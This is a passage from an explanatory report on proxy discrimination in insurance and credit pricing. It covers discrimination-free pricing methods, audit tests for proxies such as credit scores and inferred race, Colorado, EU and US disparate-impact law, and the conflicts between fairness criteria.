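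Supporters can reply that the legislature made this choice when it banned the feature. If the law says that sex should not affect what people pay, an insurer should not undo part of the ban because its customers work in jobs segregated by sex. Under the unaware price, the surcharge on builders also depends on who buys from that insurer. If half the builders and half the office workers insured by a company were women, it would charge builders 100 extra, the correct amount, while its competitor charged 220 for the same risk. The discrimination-free surcharge would be 100 at both. Men would still pay more than women on average, 530 against 470, because more of them are builders.

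Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan made a related argument in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), using data on American students. The same test score can predict different college grades for Black and white applicants, so an algorithm that ignores race ranks some applicants wrongly. They found that a college whose algorithm used race could admit a class with better predicted grades at any given share of Black students. Their proposal goes further than averaging because it uses each applicant's own race to predict that applicant's grades. Both approaches support collecting the protected feature, but only averaging gives the same result to two people who differ only in that feature.

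### Collecting the feature and choosing the weights

An insurer can't average out a feature it never recorded. Most car insurers could learn their customers' sex, but few could easily ask about race or sexual orientation, and customers may refuse to answer or distrust the reason for asking. Prince and Schwarcz add that measuring how strongly race predicts claims could tempt a company to discriminate on purpose. The measuring might also offend people because it requires sorting customers by race, whereas ordinary leakage through proxies happens without anyone doing that.

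The choice of P* matters less when the protected feature adds the same amount for everyone. In the invented market, being male adds 200 in both jobs, so different weights would raise or lower all prices by the same amount and leave the surcharge on builders at 100. In the health insurance example, smoking adds about 0.027 claims a year for women but 0.007 for men, so the surcharge on smokers can be anything between those figures, depending on how much weight the insurer gives each sex. The natural choice is each sex's share of all customers, but an insurer could pick weights that suit it commercially unless a regulator fixed them.

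Natural weights may not bring in enough money either. In the health insurance example, the resulting prices cover 110.77 of the 112 claims. Lindholm and colleagues close the gap by raising the weight on women from 44.8 percent to 48.3 percent. An insurer could also scale up all its prices.

Rare combinations are a harder problem because averaging gives them more influence. The figure for men who smoke comes from only four claims. Its weight is 15 percent in the unaware price for smokers but 55 percent in the discrimination-free price. One more claim by a man who smokes would raise the unaware price from 0.229 to 0.236 and the discrimination-free price from 0.200 to 0.223, shrinking the correction by more than half, from 0.029 to 0.013.

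Some combinations of sex and other features don't exist. If an insurer records what kind of college its customers attended, it will find no men who graduated from a girls' college, so it can't estimate what such a man would cost. It could give women all the weight, but that fails if the data also include a boys' college. Lindholm and colleagues suggest dropping the college feature, or assuming that the difference between men and women is the same whatever college they attended, though the insurer can't check that assumption with its own data.

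### Whether using the feature in training is direct discrimination

The discrimination-free price is always the same for a man and a woman with the same permitted features. That should satisfy the European directive behind *Test-Achats*, which concerns differences in what individuals pay. Suppose the insurer's use of data on sex raises a female office worker's price from 390 to 450. She might complain about the increase, but she can't say that she pays more because she is a woman, since a male office worker's price rises by the same amount.

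American law is more restrictive about race. Yang and Dobbie describe a mainstream view among lawyers that the government probably cannot constitutionally use race in a predictive algorithm, even to remove racial effects. They disagree, arguing that equal protection means the state should not treat people differently because of their race. In their view, an algorithm that omits race but relies on proxies for it violates that principle, and using race to remove those effects is consistent with it.

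Their argument about the rule's purpose is persuasive, but courts may care more that it classifies people by race. Prince and Schwarcz accept that the method "explicitly discriminates" to prevent the effects of discrimination. They expect that a law requiring companies to use it could face a constitutional challenge on the ground that it forces private firms to discriminate by race. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, which came after both papers, made such a challenge more likely to succeed. A state that wants insurers to average out race would be wise to say so in its statute and to make clear that no one's own race is used to set their price.

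### When the protected feature is missing or masked

An insurer may know the protected feature for only some customers. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, designed a neural network for this situation. It takes only permitted features as inputs but produces a separate price for each value of the protected feature. The insurer averages those prices with fixed weights. The network also estimates the protected feature for people who didn't report it, so their claims still help fit the model. On artificial data with nothing missing, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. When many customers' protected features were missing, it did much better than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records.

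The more recent *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Tianhe Zhang, Suhan Liu and Peng Shi, June 2026 version) assumes that a trusted third party holds the protected feature with random errors added to protect privacy. The insurer sends this party its customers' claims and permitted features, which it may transform first. The third party fits a model for each group and sends back the averaged prices.

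The random errors need correcting, because otherwise occupation again acts as a proxy for sex. Suppose that each driver in the invented market has a 20 percent chance of reporting the wrong sex. Of the 500 builders, 340 then appear as men and 160 as women, and half of those 160 are really men. Average claims are 638 for the apparent men and 550 for the apparent women, so the difference appears to be 88 when it is really 200. A third party that didn't correct for the errors would set the averaged price at 594 for builders and 406 for office workers. Builders would pay a surcharge of 188, of which 88 would still come from the effect of sex.

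If the third party knows the error rate, it can calculate the correct average claims for men and women. The apparent male builders have total claims of 217,000, which must equal 80 percent of the actual men's claims plus 20 percent of the actual women's. The apparent female builders have total claims of 88,000, which must equal 20 percent of the men's claims plus 80 percent of the women's. Solving these two equations gives total claims of 260,000 for the men and 45,000 for the women. The same method shows that there are 400 men and 100 women, and dividing claims by people gives the correct averages of 650 and 450. The third party can do this without learning any individual driver's sex.

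Using the wrong error rate gives the wrong result. If the third party assumed a rate of 10 percent instead of 20, the surcharge would still be about 166. Zhang and colleagues therefore also develop a method for when nobody knows the rate, and examine how much a wrong rate reduces accuracy.

Another option is to correct the inputs instead of the price. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) presents a framework for detecting and reducing "proxy capacity". Developers use demographic data, or estimates of them, to test for proxies and train an adjuster, but the model that makes the decisions never receives the demographic data. The experiments used artificial data and public datasets on Americans' incomes, and did not test a deployed system.

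Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, propose changing an existing price as little as possible. They start from a loss model that uses every feature and measure how much the price would move if the protected feature shifted slightly. They then look for the smallest change to the model's probabilities that reduces this movement to zero. If several features are protected and no single change works for all of them, they find one for each feature and combine the results.

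Miao and Pesenti also require the expected loss for each set of permitted features to stay the same, so that premiums cover claims without cross-subsidies. This limits what their method can do about leakage. Builders in the invented market would still pay 610, because the price there is just the expected loss. But when insurers add a margin for unusually large losses, the method can stop that margin from depending on a protected feature. The method is also awkward to apply to sex or race, which have no natural scale. Miao and Pesenti assign numbers to the categories and smooth them into a continuous variable, but they concede that the choice of numbers is often arbitrary.

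### Whether AI makes leakage unavoidable

Prince and Schwarcz argue that leakage is "virtually inevitable" when an AI system has plenty of data and the law bans a feature that is "directly predictive". They call a feature directly predictive when no permitted data can capture its predictive power more directly. The gene for Huntington's disease is their clearest example. A life insurer's system that can't use the test result will put weight on anything that hints at it, such as visits to a support group's website. If the insurer removes those visits from the data, the system will use some less obvious sign.

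Prince and Schwarcz think the problem is less severe when the banned feature only stands in for something a company could measure. Suppose an employer needs tall workers but doesn't record height. Its system might use applicants' Netflix viewing to guess their sex, because men are taller on average. If the employer recorded height, the system would not need to guess sex. Sex in car insurance may be becoming such a case. Prince and Schwarcz classed it as directly predictive because careful driving was hard to measure, but they expected telematics to change that. The Spanish study of young drivers supports their expectation, since the weight on being male fell to about zero once the model included distance. In the leakage formula, b would then be close to zero, so there would be almost no effect of sex for occupation to pick up.

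The formula also supports the rest of their argument if two conditions hold. The banned feature must help predict the outcome even when the model includes the permitted features, and the permitted features must carry information about the banned one. Large datasets nearly always meet the second condition, because some combination of purchases, locations and browsing will reveal almost anything, but small datasets may not. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers removed gender from a set of Japanese credit data and trained a decision tree on the rest. The tree's decisions had an association with gender of only 0.005, where 0 means none. This is evidence against the idea that every model reconstructs the features its developers remove. It doesn't refute Prince and Schwarcz, because gender may not have predicted repayment in those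 data.

Their emphasis on AI is less convincing. They write that people rarely discriminate by proxy unintentionally, and that checking obvious proxies such as zip codes usually prevents it. But the insurer in the invented market uses one permitted feature and a simple regression, and more than half of its surcharge on builders is leakage. Yang and Dobbie likewise found substantial proxy effects in nearly all the commonly used pretrial algorithms they examined, which typically rely on a short list of facts such as age and criminal history. Leakage is as old as risk classification, though AI can make a banned feature return more completely.

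More complete leakage also changes who has reason to complain. Suppose the insurer buys shopping records that let it sort builders into two groups, one 99 percent women and the other 99 percent men. It would charge the first group 452 and the second 648 without recording anyone's sex. Nearly all female builders would then pay almost exactly their expected claims, so they could no longer object that they pay for their male colleagues. But the ban on pricing by sex would have almost no effect, and the men it was meant to help would pay nearly as much as before.

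Averaging could still restore the ban, but it would be harder to do well. To separate the effect of sex from the effect of shopping habits, the insurer needs claims from men who shop like women and women who shop like men. Only about one in a hundred customers of each sex would shop that way, so the correction would depend on very few people, as it did with the men who smoked.

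## Whether tests and laws can catch proxies

The usual test for proxy leakage is to fit a model of claims without the protected feature, fit it again with the feature included, and see how much the weight on a suspected proxy changes. In the invented car market, the weight on occupation would fall from 220 to 100.

### Credit scores and race

The US Federal Trade Commission ran a test of this kind for Congress and published the results in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007). Insurers calculate these scores from a customer's credit history because people with poor scores make more claims. Critics suspected that the scores predicted claims mainly because they were proxies for race or income.

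The commission studied car policies from 2000 and 2001, supplied by five insurers with about 27 percent of the market. The insurers had not recorded race, so the commission matched customers to Social Security records and also used Hispanic surnames and neighbourhood census data. Adding the scores to a model of claims raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by about 10 percent and of Hispanic customers by about 4.2 percent. When the model also controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the increases fell to about 8.9 and 3.5 percent. So only about a tenth of the effect on Black customers, and a sixth of the effect on Hispanic customers, came from the scores acting as a proxy.

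The scores also predicted claims when Black customers were compared only with one another, which a mere stand-in for race could not do. The commission tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well but had smaller racial gaps.

Critics objected to the sample. The insurers had volunteered the data, much of which came from an earlier study for the industry, and outsiders could not check whether it was representative. One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because the commission had not used its legal power to compel companies to hand over data. The objection is serious because five other insurers might have produced a different result, but it doesn't show the direction of any error.

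Even if the figures are right, they rebut only the complaint that credit scores are a proxy for race. Nearly all of the increase for Black customers remained after the correction, so people can still object to it on the grounds that past discrimination left Black families with less money and worse credit.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

Few auditors can use Social Security records. American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, except for mortgages, and insurers seldom know it either. Auditors therefore infer it, most often by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each race and adjusts that share for where the customer lives:

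P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

Here P(area | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. Suppose half the people with some surname are Black and half are white. If 4 in every 1,000 Black residents of the state live in the customer's zip code, but only 1 in every 1,000 white residents, the chance that the customer is Black is 0.5 × 0.004 ÷ (0.5 × 0.004 + 0.5 × 0.001), or 80 percent. If the customer moves to a zip code where those figures are reversed, the chance falls to 20 percent. A newer version of the method also uses first names.

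Federal agencies relied on such guesses in 2013, when they ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over the pricing of car loans. House Republican staff called the method "junk science". *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines how much the errors matter, using the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race when they registered. The researchers gave each voter the average car insurance premium for someone of the same age and sex in the same zip code. They measured racial gaps in premiums twice, once with the voters' own answers and once with guesses from their names and addresses.

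The guesses were right for 81 percent of voters, but they labelled 32 percent of Black voters as white. Such mistakes should make a gap look smaller, because each labelled group includes members of the other. When race was taken from the voters' own answers, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. Xin and colleagues calculated that mixing the groups would, by itself, reduce the measured gap to $1.71.

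| Gap compared with white voters, per month | Voters' own answers | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

For Black voters, the gap measured with inferred race was larger than the true gap. The method recognises a Black voter more easily in a mostly Black zip code than in a mostly white one, so the inferred label partly reflects where someone lives, which sets the premium in these data. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still $2.27 with inferred race and $1.74 with the race voters reported.

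An auditor who has only the inferred labels can't tell whether they exaggerate a gap or hide part of it. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such audits as a way to find possible problems, and suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's own answers instead. In their data, errors in the labels were unusually likely to be linked to the premium, because every voter's premium depended only on zip code, age and sex. That link might be weaker for an insurer that also prices by driving record.

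### Thirty-four car insurers in Illinois

Even with perfect data on race, the test for proxies can go wrong because of how auditors calculate its margin of error. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examined the version that compares weights in two regressions of the insurer's prices, one with the protected feature and one without. Whether a shift in the weight is larger than chance would produce depends on its variance:

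variance of the shift = variance of the first weight + variance of the second weight − 2 × their covariance

According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice treats the two regressions as independent and leaves out the last term, the covariance. But both regressions use the same prices, so their weights rise and fall together. Omitting the covariance makes the margin of error much too wide, so real shifts look like chance.

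Huang and Hooker tried both versions on car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica and Consumer Reports published in 2017. The quotes came from 34 insurers in 923 Illinois zip codes, all for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a Toyota Camry. The protected feature was whether most residents of the zip code were not white, which was true of 104 zip codes. The suspected proxy was the average amount that insurers paid out per insured car in the area.

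The corrected margin of error was on average 92 percent smaller than the usual one. For Farmers Automobile, the weight on local losses moved by 22.2 percent when the regression included race. That shift was 1.07 standard errors under the usual formula, short of the 1.645 needed for significance, and 12.59 under the corrected formula.

| Proxy test | Insurers out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Significant under the usual formula | 0 |
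| Significant under the corrected formula | 34 |
| Significant under the corrected formula, and a shift of more than 10 percent | 16 |

Only the last group counts as flagged under Huang and Hooker's rule, which requires a shift to be both large and statistically significant. The 10 percent threshold for a large shift was their own judgement. It flagged Geico Indemnity, whose weight moved by 10.2 percent, but not Metropolitan Group, whose weight moved by 9.3 percent. Once the formula is corrected, the results depend almost entirely on where the threshold is set.

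Two regressions fitted to the same data have correlated weights even when the outcome is partly random, as claims are, so a test on claims needs the covariance just as a test on prices does. Huang and Hooker's explanation of the mistake, that a pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer, is therefore too narrow.

Huang and Hooker's second test checks whether people in mostly non-white areas pay more than people in other areas with similar losses. It reverses the usual burden of proof. Under an ordinary significance test, an insurer with little data can pass because nobody can prove a gap. Here an insurer passes only if the data show that the gap is small, and the result is "insufficient information" if the data are too sparse to tell. They required the ratio of the two prices to lie between 0.8 and 1.25 and the gap to be below 5 percent of the average premium, or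 $18.51 a year.

All 34 insurers failed, with gaps of $34 to $158 a year after the regression controlled for local losses and whether the zip code was in Chicago. But 17 met the ratio limit and failed only the stricter dollar limit, so a regulator that adopted the ratio limit alone would have cleared half of the insurers.

The insurance industry disputed ProPublica's original analysis because an area's average losses may differ from those of a particular insurer's customers. The loss figures also date from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017. Huang and Hooker accept these limits and use the results to illustrate their method, not to judge any insurer.

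### What a test on prices can miss

The proxy test can also miss a proxy when auditors apply it to prices. Suppose the insurer in the invented market deletes sex and charges builders 610 and office workers 390. Because occupation completely explains these prices, adding sex to a regression of prices leaves the weight on occupation at 220. The insurer passes, although 120 of that surcharge comes from sex. An auditor can detect this only by running the regression on claims instead of prices.

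The weights moved in Illinois because the auditors' regressions left out most of what the insurers used to set prices. On average, the regressions behind the second test explained only 44 percent of the variation in quotes. A shift therefore suggests that something else in an insurer's formula correlates with an area's racial make-up, but it doesn't show that the insurer put too much weight on local losses. An auditor with better information about the formula would see a smaller shift, whether or not any leakage had occurred.

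Regulators can avoid this problem by testing insurance claims data, as the Federal Trade Commission did, and comparing the results with what the insurer charges. That requires the insurer's own records, which outsiders with only online quotes don't have.

### Colorado's insurance law

Colorado has tried to make insurers do the testing themselves. Its Senate Bill 21-169 bars unfair discrimination in any insurance practice based on race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. It also applies to insurers' use of outside consumer data and any algorithms or models that rely on that data, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021).

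The act's definition of unfair discrimination has three parts. The data or model must correlate with a protected feature, its use must lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for the protected group, and that outcome must be worse than the reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs, can explain. An insurer can therefore discriminate unfairly without intending to, but a racial gap in prices is not enough by itself to meet the definition.

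The third part of the definition is ambiguous about leakage. Builders in the invented market cost 220 more than office workers on average, so an insurer could argue that its surcharge matches their losses. A critic could reply that building work accounts for only 100 of that difference. The definition doesn't specify which comparison applies, so it is unclear whether the law covers leakage.

The state's first rules under the act covered individual life insurance. Since October 15, 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* has also covered private car insurance and health benefit plans. Insurers that use outside data must keep an inventory of their models, have the board or one of its committees oversee them, and take responsibility for data they buy from other companies. Outside data includes credit scores, shopping habits, education and, for car insurers, recordings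 of how people drive. Car and health insurers had to file their first compliance reports by July 1, 2026. The act protects many features, but the regulation requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only by race.

The regulation also obliges insurers to describe the quantitative testing they carry out under requirements "established by the Division", but it contains no test or threshold. The Colorado Division of Insurance drafted a testing rule for life insurers in 2023, and Xin and colleagues still described it as a draft in March 2026. Insurers therefore had to manage the risk of discrimination without an official way to measure it.

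Under the draft, a life insurer would infer race from names and addresses and check whether approval rates or premiums differ by race. The insurer would fail that check if a gap were statistically significant and exceeded 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5 percent of the average premium. A further step would look for the cause by fitting the model with and without race and checking whether the weight on any non-traditional feature changes. This step would share the weakness of the Illinois test because it also uses the insurer's decisions and prices instead of claims.

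New York's insurance regulator takes a looser approach. It asks insurers to show that the data they use don't serve as a proxy for a protected feature, and lists several statistics they might calculate. Huang and Hooker point out that the guidance doesn't settle whether insurers should adjust those statistics for differences in risk. An insurer can therefore choose the version that makes its prices look better.

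### True risk factors in European law

Under European law, whether a proxy for sex is allowed depends on whether it affects the risk in its own right. The 2004 directive behind *Test-Achats* bans both direct and indirect sex discrimination, so a neutral pricing rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage must be appropriate and necessary.

After the judgment, the European Commission published guidelines in January 2012 that let insurers charge more for cars with powerful engines, even though men drive them more often, because engine size is a true risk factor. But insurers may not base car premiums on a driver's height or weight, because these would predict risk mainly by indicating the driver's sex.

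This rule works well at the two ends of the range but not for the features in between. Occupation in the invented market would probably pass, since building work raises the expected claims of men and women alike. The guidelines don't specify whether the insurer may then charge the full 220 or only the 100 that building work adds. A court could decide that the requirement for a rule to be "necessary" also covers the size of a surcharge, in which case an insurer that could separate the two effects should charge 100. The guidelines let insurers record customers' sex for purposes such as monitoring their mix of customers, so a European insurer could collect the data needed to separate the effects.

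The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. Companies that develop these high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to correct them, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. An insurer must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

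The act lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they follow certain safeguards and the processing is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This removes one obstacle to testing for proxies. But like Colorado's regulation, the act sets no threshold for when a shift or a price gap is too large. It requires developers to look for discrimination that other EU laws forbid, so the uncertainty about true risk factors under those laws remains.

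### The retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, the main legal tool against proxies outside insurance codes has been the doctrine of disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent. This matters because proxies usually leak demographic information without anyone intending it. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or passing scores on general ability tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful regardless of the company's motive.

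President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order cannot repeal a statute, but it directed agencies to change their regulations and priorities. In September 2025 the housing department (HUD) said it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. The Justice Department rescinded disparate impact provisions in its own regulations that December, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

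On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed removing its rules on disparate impact in housing. HUD has applied these rules to home insurers, who sued unsuccessfully for an exemption. The law firm Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) reports that HUD argued courts, rather than an agency, should decide when a practice has an unjustified discriminatory effect.

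The proposal would leave the Fair Housing Act unchanged, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the act allows disparate impact claims. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that the protection would still become harder to enforce, because each case would require more litigation over what the law means. That burden would fall mostly on tenants and buyers, who rarely have the data or experts needed to examine a company's model.

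The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has gone further on lending. Regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since the 1970s. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April, replaces that language with a statement that the act does not recognise the test. The rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

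The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the act, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other features. Unlike the main statutes on employment and housing, the act has no phrase about the effects of an action. The Supreme Court has treated such phrases as important evidence that Congress wanted to cover unintended harm. The original regulation relied on committee reports instead of the text.

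Opponents also found evidence in the text. The act requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which makes little sense if every violation must be intentional. Opponents also pointed out that one of the housing provisions in the 2015 case had no language about effects. Their strongest evidence outside the text is a 1976 Senate report, which said courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. Judges who give weight to such reports have good reason to reject the CFPB's reading. The question is harder for judges who rely on the wording alone, because both sides can explain it.

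The CFPB fears that the doctrine will lead lenders to consider race when they design their policies, to avoid being sued over unequal results, and that uncertainty will discourage them from using cheaper or more innovative methods. Supporters of the rule add that a lender who deliberately uses a proxy to exclude Black applicants would still break the law. Opponents reply that the CFPB has given no examples of lenders considering race for this reason, and that intent is hard to prove, especially when an AI model makes the decision.

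The opponents are right about leakage. A lender that deletes race and fits a model in good faith has no discriminatory intent, so a law limited to intent would not apply, even if other variables stand in for race. But the CFPB's worry has some basis. Although measuring a racial gap treats nobody differently, choosing between two models because of their racial results comes closer to taking race into account. A rule requiring lenders to remove the part of a variable's weight that reflects race would target leakage directly and give them less reason to aim for equal results, but disparate impact doctrine has never been that precise.

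### Lawsuits from both sides

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The first, pending in federal court in Washington, D.C., seeks to vacate the rule, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The civil rights group National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. They argue that the rule's changes undermine equal access to credit. The NCLC, which represents them, says discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products" (Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

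New Jersey, meanwhile, has moved in the opposite direction with a new disparate impact rule, and a lenders' group, the Mortgage Bankers Association, has asked a federal court to strike it down. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association says the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

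For now, lenders cannot safely stop testing for unequal effects because, according to Mondaq, disparate impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A mortgage lender can still face a federal claim over a neutral rule that shuts out Black applicants without good reason. If the CFPB's rule survives, a borrower with the same complaint about a car loan or credit card may have to rely on state law, and some states offer much less protection than New Jersey.

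## Whether individuals or groups should be treated alike

An auditor who finds that men pay more than women still has to decide whether the gap is unfair. Computer scientists have proposed definitions of fairness that would settle the question, and most belong to one of two families. Individual fairness means treating people alike if they are alike in the relevant respects. Group fairness means equalizing some statistic, such as the average price or the error rate, across protected groups.

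### Measuring how alike two people are

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They start with a distance, d(x, y), that measures how different two people are for the purpose of a particular decision. The decision is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

difference in how x and y are treated ≤ d(x, y)

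If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, for example, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most 5 percentage points. For an insurer, treatment means the price, and Boonen and colleagues suggest expected loss as a natural measure of how similar two customers are. By that measure, a female builder in the invented car market (expected claims of 450) and a male office worker (550) are 100 apart. An insurer that deletes sex breaks the rule because it charges them 610 and 390, a difference of 220.

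Someone who thinks sex should not count would choose a different distance. A man and a woman in the same job would be 0 apart, and a builder and an office worker would be 100 apart, the amount that building work adds. Under this distance, the best-estimate price breaks the rule because it charges male builders 650 and female builders 450. The unaware price also breaks it because it adds a surcharge of 220 for builders. The discrimination-free price satisfies the rule because it averages sex out and charges builders 550 and office workers 450.

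Under this definition, whether an insurer should use sex therefore depends on who sets the distance. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They admitted that justifying a distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach.

The rule also limits how much prices can differ but doesn't require them to differ at all. Charging everyone 500 satisfies it however distance is measured. The rule also doesn't ensure that people with higher expected claims pay more. When distance is measured by expected claims, the discrimination-free price satisfies the rule even though it charges the female builder 100 more than the male office worker, whose expected claims are 100 higher than hers.

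### Three group criteria in the invented market

The simplest group criterion is equal average prices, which computer scientists call statistical or demographic parity. It requires an insurer to charge men and women the same average premium, even if one sex claims far more. Boonen and colleagues give the example of private health insurance in Ireland, where premiums within a plan do not vary with a customer's health.

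Equal errors, or equalized odds, compares people who turn out to have the same outcome. This standard requires a lender to refuse the same share of men and women among applicants who would have repaid a loan. It requires an insurer to charge the same average premium to men and women who end up with the same claims.

Cost matching compares people who pay the same price. If some men and some women pay 500, the men's claims and the women's claims must each average 500, and the same match between price and average claims must hold at every other price.

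| Price | Men's average | Women's average | Does it match cost in both sexes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate (sex used) | 630 | 370 | Yes |
| Unaware (sex removed) | 566 | 434 | No: at 610, men cost 650 and women 450 |
| Discrimination-free (sex averaged out) | 530 | 470 | No: at 550, men cost 650 and women 450 |
| Same price for everyone | 500 | 500 | No: at 500, men cost 630 and women 370 |

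The gap of 60 that remains after the insurer averages out sex comes entirely from men and women having different jobs. The share of builders is 60 percentage points higher among men, and builders pay 100 more. An insurer that ignores each customer's sex can close the gap only by charging everyone 500.

An insurer that uses sex in pricing can equalise the averages and keep the surcharge, for example by taking 30 off every man's discrimination-free price and adding 30 to every woman's. Both sexes would then pay 500 on average, but a female builder would pay 580 and a male builder 520, although her expected claims are 200 lower. Dwork and colleagues propose a more careful version called fair affirmative action. They require equal outcomes across the groups, apply the distance rule strictly within each group, and relax it between them. The idea makes most sense when a group's records understate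 its members' potential, which is hard to argue for men, who have more crashes.

The discrimination-free price also fails the test of equal errors. Suppose again that every claim costs 5,000 and nobody claims twice in a year. The men who claim have paid 533 on average, and the women who claim have paid 474. Among people who don't claim, men have paid 530 on average and women 470.

Prices that ignore sex cannot match cost in this market, because all builders would pay the same amount, while expected claims are 650 for male builders and 450 for female builders. An insurer could match the average cost for each sex by charging builders 717 and office workers 283, which would bring in 630 per man and 370 per woman. But a female builder would then pay 267 more than her expected claims, and a male office worker 267 less. To match cost at every price without using sex, the insurer would need another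 fact that explains why men claim more, such as how far each customer drives.

### When individual fairness also equalises groups

Dwork and colleagues worked out how large a gap between groups individual fairness allows in a yes-or-no decision. The limit is the Earthmover distance, which is the smallest average change that would turn one group's mix of people into the other's. The same calculation works for prices. For the women's mix of jobs to match the men's, 60 in every 100 women would have to change jobs. If the distance between people ignores sex and the two jobs are 100 apart, the limit is 0.6 × 100, or 60, which is the gap under the discrimination-free price. If the distance is instead the difference in expected claims, the limit is 260, which is the gap under the best-estimate price.

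Individual fairness keeps two groups' average prices close only if the groups are already similar in the traits used to measure how similar two people are. If the groups differ a lot in those traits, an insurer that wants equal average prices has to require them separately.

Equal averages alone are also poor protection, because an organisation can reach them by choosing the wrong people. Dwork and colleagues describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take little care to find the best ones. The firms can then use the poor results as an excuse to hire fewer minority candidates later.

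### Why the criteria conflict

When average claims differ between groups, cost matching is incompatible with equal average prices, as when men's premiums average 630 and women's 370. The conflict between cost matching and equal errors is less obvious, since both seem to require that a prediction work equally well for everyone.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it is nearly always unavoidable. They considered scores that estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome and set three conditions:

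- Among people with a given score, the share who have the outcome equals the score in each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or if the outcome is equally common in both groups.

The invented market shows why. With claims of 5,000 each, 12.6 percent of men and 7.4 percent of women claim in a year. Let y be the average score of people who claim and x the average score of people who don't. Equal errors require x and y to be the same for both sexes. Cost matching requires each sex's average score to equal the share who claim:

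men: 0.874x + 0.126y = 0.126
women: 0.926x + 0.074y = 0.074

The men's equation gives x = 0.144 × (1 − y), and the women's gives x = 0.080 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0. The insurer would then have to know in advance who will claim, and charge those people 5,000 and everyone else nothing. This would no longer be insurance. If men and women claimed equally often, the two equations would be identical and many pairs of values would satisfy them.

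Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the two groups' rates are nearly equal. Their result doesn't depend on the scoring method, so it applies to an experienced underwriter as much as to an algorithm.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for decisions that label people high or low risk. Write p for the share of a group who have the outcome, PPV for the share of high-risk labels that are correct, FNR for the share of people with the outcome whom the label misses, and FPR for the share of people without it who get the label anyway. Then

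FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

When two groups have different rates of the predicted outcome and high-risk labels are correct equally often in both, the groups can't also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless every high-risk label is correct or nobody gets one. Chouldechova applied this result to COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended.

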